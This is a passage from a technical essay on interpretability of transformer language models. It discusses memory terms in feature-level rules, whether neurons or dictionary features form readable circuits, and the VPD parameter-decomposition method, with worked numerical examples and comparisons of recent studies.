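*A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) applies the equation to networks that predict how an environment will change. If such a model exposes only some of its internal variables, the exact equation for those variables contains memory and noise. The paper argues that this memory can last no longer than the model's context window, the past input it can use. Within that limit, the memory lasts longer in deeper networks, because each layer's attention mixes a history that the layers below have already mixed. The memory spans successive moments in the environment, and depth affects only how long it lasts.

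*From Embeddings to Dyson Series* (2026) treats a transformer's depth as time. It compares the forward pass to a Dyson series, which adds up the effects of repeated interactions in quantum physics. A related identity underlies the Mori-Zwanzig equation, but the comparison covers the full forward pass, so there are no discarded variables to produce memory.

Some newer architectures have memory across layers by design. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes attention residuals, in which the input to layer $l$ is a weighted sum of all earlier layers' outputs,

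$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i ,$$

with weights that can differ from layer to layer. A standard residual stream gives every earlier output the same weight, so its running total is all that the next layer needs. With attention residuals, a single layer's input is not enough to compute the next one, because the next layer may weight the earlier outputs differently. Closure then fails even for the full activation, unless the state includes the stored outputs.

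### Memory in a feature-level rule

In a standard transformer, the full activation has no memory across layers, so any memory in a feature-level rule comes from what the features leave out. Nobody appears to have applied the Mori-Zwanzig equation to dictionary features. Treating the feature strengths $z$ as the variables the equation tracks and the left-out part $r$ as the variables it eliminates is an analogy, although the structure of the residual stream supports it.

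Each block adds its output to the stream, so whatever the dictionary misses at one layer remains unaccounted for at the next unless a block cancels it or the next dictionary picks it up. In a direction that no block writes to, the equivalent of $D$ is exactly 1, and the kernel doesn't decay. Erasing information from the stream requires computation, such as the resetting of values in Hänni and colleagues' construction.

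Suppose a feature for a Polish surname is active at layer 5, and the MLP writes a faint signal that the text may be about Poland, in a direction missing from the dictionary. By layer 9, other blocks have erased the surname feature. Layer 9 then uses the faint signal to activate a Poland feature at layer 10. The surname feature from layer 5 can predict the Poland feature even though the features at layer 9 can't, so the best feature-level rule has to include features from several layers back.

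If the surname feature had still been active at layer 9, the rule would not have needed layer 5. The stream carries both features and errors forward, so a long-lived $r$ produces memory only when it preserves information that the current features no longer contain.

In a network, the side tank's unknown start corresponds to information that enters the stream with a token but that no dictionary along the way captures, such as some detail of a rare word. This information can influence later features, but it can't be recovered from the history of features. It counts as noise only in the feature-level rule, because a researcher who records the full activation can see it.

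What counts as memory depends on the projection, so a measurement should define each term by which inputs help predict the features. A researcher could train three predictors of the same type for the features at layer 10. Suppose the first receives only the features at layer 9 and leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. The second also receives the features from layers 1 to 8, which reduces this to 12%, and the third adds $r$, which reduces it to 2%. Then 8 percentage points would count as memory, 10 as noise, and the last 2 as the predictor's limitations. The predictors would have to be fairly simple so that they could not act as lookup tables.

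Like the merged cycle AABBAABB..., a description with memory but no noise could be informationally closed and still fail the two-route test.

Nobody seems to have made this measurement. In the closest result, Engels and colleagues predicted up to about 10% of SAE error from reconstructions of the preceding stream and block outputs. This could reflect memory, but the regressions were linear and went back only one layer. They also predicted the error itself, which may not affect the next features. And the attention and MLP dictionaries took the blocks' true outputs as input, and those outputs already reflected the omitted part of the stream.

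*Transformer Dynamics* reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream show strong continuity from layer to layer. This is consistent with slow forgetting, but the result describes the whole stream, and persistent features would produce continuity even if $r$ were zero at every layer. Cross-layer transcoders have connections that look like memory terms, though some may only be shortcuts past intermediate features.

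There are also no measurements of how fast $r$ fades with depth or how strongly it is coupled to the features. One experiment could address both by changing a feature at layer 5, running the network to layer 9, and restoring the layer-9 features to their original strengths while leaving the altered $r$ in place. Any change that remained at layer 10 would have travelled through $r$. Repeating this with longer and shorter gaps between the change and the restoration would trace out the kernel.

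A network would need many kernels. In a fluid whose equations don't change over time, a single kernel that depends only on elapsed time can be enough. In an 18-layer network, each pair of layers could have a different kernel, which makes 136 kernels for nonadjacent layers alone, and attention would add connections between token positions. If each layer has its own dictionary, a feature may also seem to vanish only because the next dictionary divides the activation differently. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains one dictionary on all layers to study how information moves through the residual stream, which would avoid this problem.

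Engineers use memory terms because they can't observe what their simulations leave out, but interpretability researchers can record $r$, so a memory term could help them find a missing feature. If the surname feature at layer 5 improved predictions at layer 10, they could search the errors at the layers in between for the direction that carried the signal, add it to the dictionary, and check whether the layer 5 feature still improved the predictions.

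## Neurons and parameter components as rival levels

Anyone with a network's weights can list all its neurons and compute their values exactly, whereas features have to be learned by a second model, which can miss some. Researchers turned to dictionaries of features mainly because neurons seemed unreadable, which several studies from 2026 dispute. If neurons are readable, they might give interpretability researchers a description that omits nothing.

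A list of neurons leaves no remainder only if it is complete. The residual stream is a running sum, so all the earlier neurons, together with attention and the token's starting vector, determine the next ones. This holds for any transformer, including one with random weights. But Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and a readable explanation can name only a few of them. The activation then splits as before into the named neurons' contributions and a remainder $r$, which is now the sum of all the others' contributions.

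This remainder can matter even if every neuron in it is weak. Suppose 4,000 weak neurons each add or subtract 0.01 along the direction that a later neuron reads. If their signs are independent, the total is typically about 0.63, which could be enough to switch the later neuron on. A short list of neurons must therefore pass the same test as a list of features. The one advantage of using neurons is that a researcher can look up which ones produced the remainder.

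### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 other pairs. They kept the top neurons as the circuit and set the rest to their average values. A circuit is faithful if the model keeps its preference for the right verb when the other neurons are averaged. It is complete if removing it reduces this preference as much as removing all the neurons.

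About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and the circuits were as small as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. This is probably because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' coordinates a special role, while the output is already in the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates. A better ranking method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation that fits the current input.

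The result removes one argument for dictionaries, but it covers only a choice between two verb forms in templated sentences. The experiment also held the neurons outside the circuit at their average values, which is a constant correction like those used in closure models. It measured the network's final preference, so it doesn't show whether the 200 neurons could predict one another.

### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

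Neurons in current models can take negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, of a neuron separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, in 2023, Bricken and colleagues' rater could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron of a small one-layer model.

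Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Cammarata also thinks the early evidence from vision models is due to their architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after architectural improvements that kept the size and training data the same.

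In contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) finds that in AlexNet, another early image model, explanations based on neurons are less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet's old architecture might explain this result too, but Cammarata's retraining experiment used a different network.

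The 90% figure also depends on how weak a response has to be before it stops counting. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easy it is to tell the texts that activate a unit from other texts. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the sample covered their full range. Weak activations still write to the residual stream, so a label that fits only the strong ones doesn't describe all of the neuron's effect.

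Shone and Dunlap look instead at the fixed vector that a neuron writes to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John credited with a Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output does only one thing. Their estimate of about 1% for contributing unrelated concepts at once is based on outputs, so it doesn't count cases like this one.

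Closure depends on the neuron's output. Merging two states is harmless if both lead to the same future, and later layers receive the same vector from this neuron whichever John the text is about. Those layers may still need information about which John it is, but it would have to come from other neurons. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If so, one set of labels could serve many layers, whereas separately trained dictionaries may divide each layer differently.

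Liu, Miao and colleagues (*NeuronScope*, 2026) start from the opposite premise, that polysemantic neurons are widespread. Their method sorts each neuron's activity into several semantic modes and describes each one separately, which predicts activations better than a single description does. Tigges and colleagues also identify each neuron's modes, based on the circuits it takes part in, and find that most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of the causal effect.

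Some of this disagreement is about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another, as the "John" neuron does.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether written descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour. Given the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the restorable damage from deleting the neuron. That figure covers strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

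### Keeping only the strongest neurons

The most direct evidence on whether a few neurons are enough comes from deleting the rest. Tigges and colleagues did this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

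This comes close to running a closed rule through the whole network. The pruned model computes each layer's strong neurons from those of earlier layers, and nothing restores what it has dropped. Errors can therefore accumulate, as they do in an *a posteriori* test of a turbulence model. Attention still runs, as does a shared expert that the team left untouched. A two-route test would also check whether the same neurons are strong in the pruned and original models, which the loss does not measure.

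A 2.9% rise isn't negligible either. It would raise a loss of 2.0 to 2.058. On the invented curve used earlier, training with only a tenth of the compute raises the loss by 0.2, so a rise of 0.058 is equivalent to losing about half of the compute.

In its reply, inneratom-ai permits the same 2.9% rise and measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within it. The models range from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and 17 are dense, meaning they have no router. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token grows from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number grows much less in the other families (6.1-fold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite), but they also cover a narrower range of sizes.

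Larger models need more neurons partly because they do more. Their loss also starts lower, so a 2.9% rise allows a smaller absolute increase. The counts show that the list of neurons for one token can be far too long for a person to read, even if every entry is clear. They are not evidence that any individual neuron is hard to read.

The choice of threshold also matters here. With the shared expert included, the model that Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends them only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The reply does not yet include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

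A much shorter list of neurons may be enough if something replaces the missing ones. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the error in the MLP's output was larger than the output's variance. The trained linear map that rescued the model's predictions works like a closure model, since it uses the strong neurons to estimate the part of the missing neurons' contribution that the predictions depend on. But adding a learned map gives up part of the appeal of using the network's own units.

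testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether findings like these extend beyond the prompts that researchers studied, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in new situations. The objection has more force against a fixed circuit, such as the 200 neurons for verb agreement, than against a rule that picks the strongest neurons afresh for each token. Neither has a guarantee on unusual text.

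### Readable neurons in a crowded stream

Even if Linsefors is right that noise keeps superposition out of the MLP neurons, those neurons still pass information through a crowded residual stream. Readable neurons would therefore have interference weights between them, which Turner and colleagues expect even for a perfect set of features.

Suppose 320 strong neurons in one layer write with equal strength in random directions of a 4,096-dimensional stream. By the earlier estimate of $\sqrt{k/d}$, they add interference of about 0.28 to a later neuron's input, compared with 1 from a neuron that writes exactly along the direction the later neuron reads. After 30 such layers, the interference would be about 1.5 if nothing removed it. Training arranges the directions better than chance would, but a rule that kept only the connections that look sensible could still mispredict when the later neuron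 fires.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a version called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which builds on an earlier method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). Both write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

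$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each subcomponent reads the activation $x$ along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$, so its output is $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$. $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce, and training keeps it small. A neuron's input weights also have this form, with $u_c$ pointing to that neuron alone. A subcomponent can therefore match a single neuron or involve many.

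Features and neurons describe the network's state, while subcomponents describe the function that turns one state into the next. The subcomponents and $\Delta$ add up to the original weights, so together they reproduce every layer exactly. Whether the few subcomponents that matter on a given input are enough remains to be tested.

To find them, the method trains a separate network to estimate an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output, measured by KL divergence. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays on. One with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between, and no combination of these settings should change the output. SPD tries random combinations, and VPD also searches for the ones that change the output most, much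 like the stricter circuit test in the comment on Drori's post.

This requirement discourages feature splitting. Suppose the method replaced one mechanism with three copies, each marked as important only on its own narrow set of inputs. On any input, the two "unimportant" copies might also be on, which would make the output three times too large. Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with between half and four times their usual number of subcomponents, and each ended up using about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given.

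### What VPD found in a language model

Researchers had applied SPD to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use across these matrices, fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons. An average of 205 subcomponents were important for each token.

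The last column below gives the share of the original model's training compute at which it had reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use, without $\Delta$ | Loss | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 to 3.02 | 12% to 8% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents loses a good deal of performance. Leaving the others on at random strengths works better than deleting them all, so together the "unimportant" ones must carry something that the model uses. VPD replaces the whole network and still scores close to the 10% for the SAE, which was applied at a single layer of GPT-4, but the two models are too different to rank the methods firmly.

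VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders on the same small model and with the same number of active units when each method used its standard training. This advantage disappeared when the methods used matching objectives, although VPD was less sensitive to the choice of objective.

VPD's treatment of attention is harder for a dictionary of MLP features to match. The score that determines how much one token draws on another is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. In the second layer, one pair directs attention to recent tokens, and its weights are spread across several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had little effect. Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they cannot represent such a step. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their decomposition to edit by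 hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

### How interference returns

The decomposition allows more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, so that it can find mechanisms that act on features in superposition. The subcomponents' reading directions then have to overlap. If an input belongs to one subcomponent, $v_c \cdot x$ is usually slightly nonzero for many others, and each of them writes a little noise. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish how strongly a subcomponent responds from whether its response matters.

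Noise of this kind can have little effect when subcomponents are removed at random but a large effect when a particular combination is removed. Suppose 400 unimportant subcomponents affect one later reading, half of them by $+0.03$ and half by $-0.03$, so that their effects cancel. Switching each one off with probability one half typically changes the reading by about 0.3, while switching off only the positive ones changes it by 6.

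VPD's results show a similar contrast. An adversary searched for damaging combinations, but could alter only what the method had marked as unimportant. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable. As with the stricter circuit test, an adversary without limits could exploit noise, so the largest figures alone don't show that the decomposition is wrong.

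Unrelated mechanisms can also end up in one subcomponent. If two circuits read the same direction $v$ and write to $u_1$ and $u_2$, their sum is

$$u_1 v^\top + u_2 v^\top = (u_1 + u_2)\,v^\top ,$$

which has the form of a single subcomponent. In one toy model that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, 64 circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide, and groups of eight can merge in this way. VPD adds a penalty for subcomponents that are important too often, which encourages it to separate them. Even so, some decompositions seemed to contain subcomponents with two unrelated jobs, one for positive readings and one for negative. Cammarata's poles separate a neuron's two signs for much the same reason.

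### Is one level privileged?

One position is that features are the network's real variables and neurons merely implement them. On this reasoning, Bricken and colleagues, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, looked for more features than neurons because they believed the MLP represented more features than it had neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats features as the more general and expressive unit, and defines a feature as any structure in activation space that corresponds to a human concept. That definition is convenient for people interpreting a network, but it gives no reason to expect the next layer to depend only on those structures.

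Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues argue instead that neurons are the mechanism itself and that a learned dictionary replaces it with a proxy. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide some of the best evidence for this view. In 13 open transcoders, they found that many features were copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. These features were a minority of each dictionary but made up around half or more of the activity in late layers. The transcoders' slopes also matched the MLP's mainly on these features, so the other features are less likely to respond correctly to small interventions.

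But the dictionary features that don't copy neurons aren't all artifacts of training. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred under another random seed, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. In a dictionary of a million, 22,000 recurred, and only 10,500 were copies. Something other than single neurons makes the remaining features recur. Transcoders also had features for specific two-word phrases, which fired on the right phrase in about 76% of cases, while the best-matching neurons almost never did. The case for neurons also applies only inside the MLP, because the residual stream has no preferred coordinates.

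Bushnaq and colleagues object to neurons and attention heads because they don't always correspond to single computations, and to transcoders because their mathematical form differs from the network's, which makes it hard to turn an explanation into a change of weights. Their own method has so far worked on a small model, and they acknowledge that one must first accept that a large network has true mechanisms to find.

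The remaining position is that the right level depends on the purpose. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely, towards nearer-term safety work and descriptions at several levels of abstraction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, show that neurons can be useful for limited purposes. Neurons they chose without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods.

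A detector doesn't need closure, because it reads one state and doesn't predict the next. Closure matters for forecasting what a model will do on an input nobody has run, and this limits the choice of level. Several levels can be closed at once, as the molecule count and the full list of molecules are in the Ehrenfest model, so closure need not single out one level. It can rule out a level if predictions from short lists of its variables keep requiring variables left off the list, as they have for neurons, features and subcomponents.
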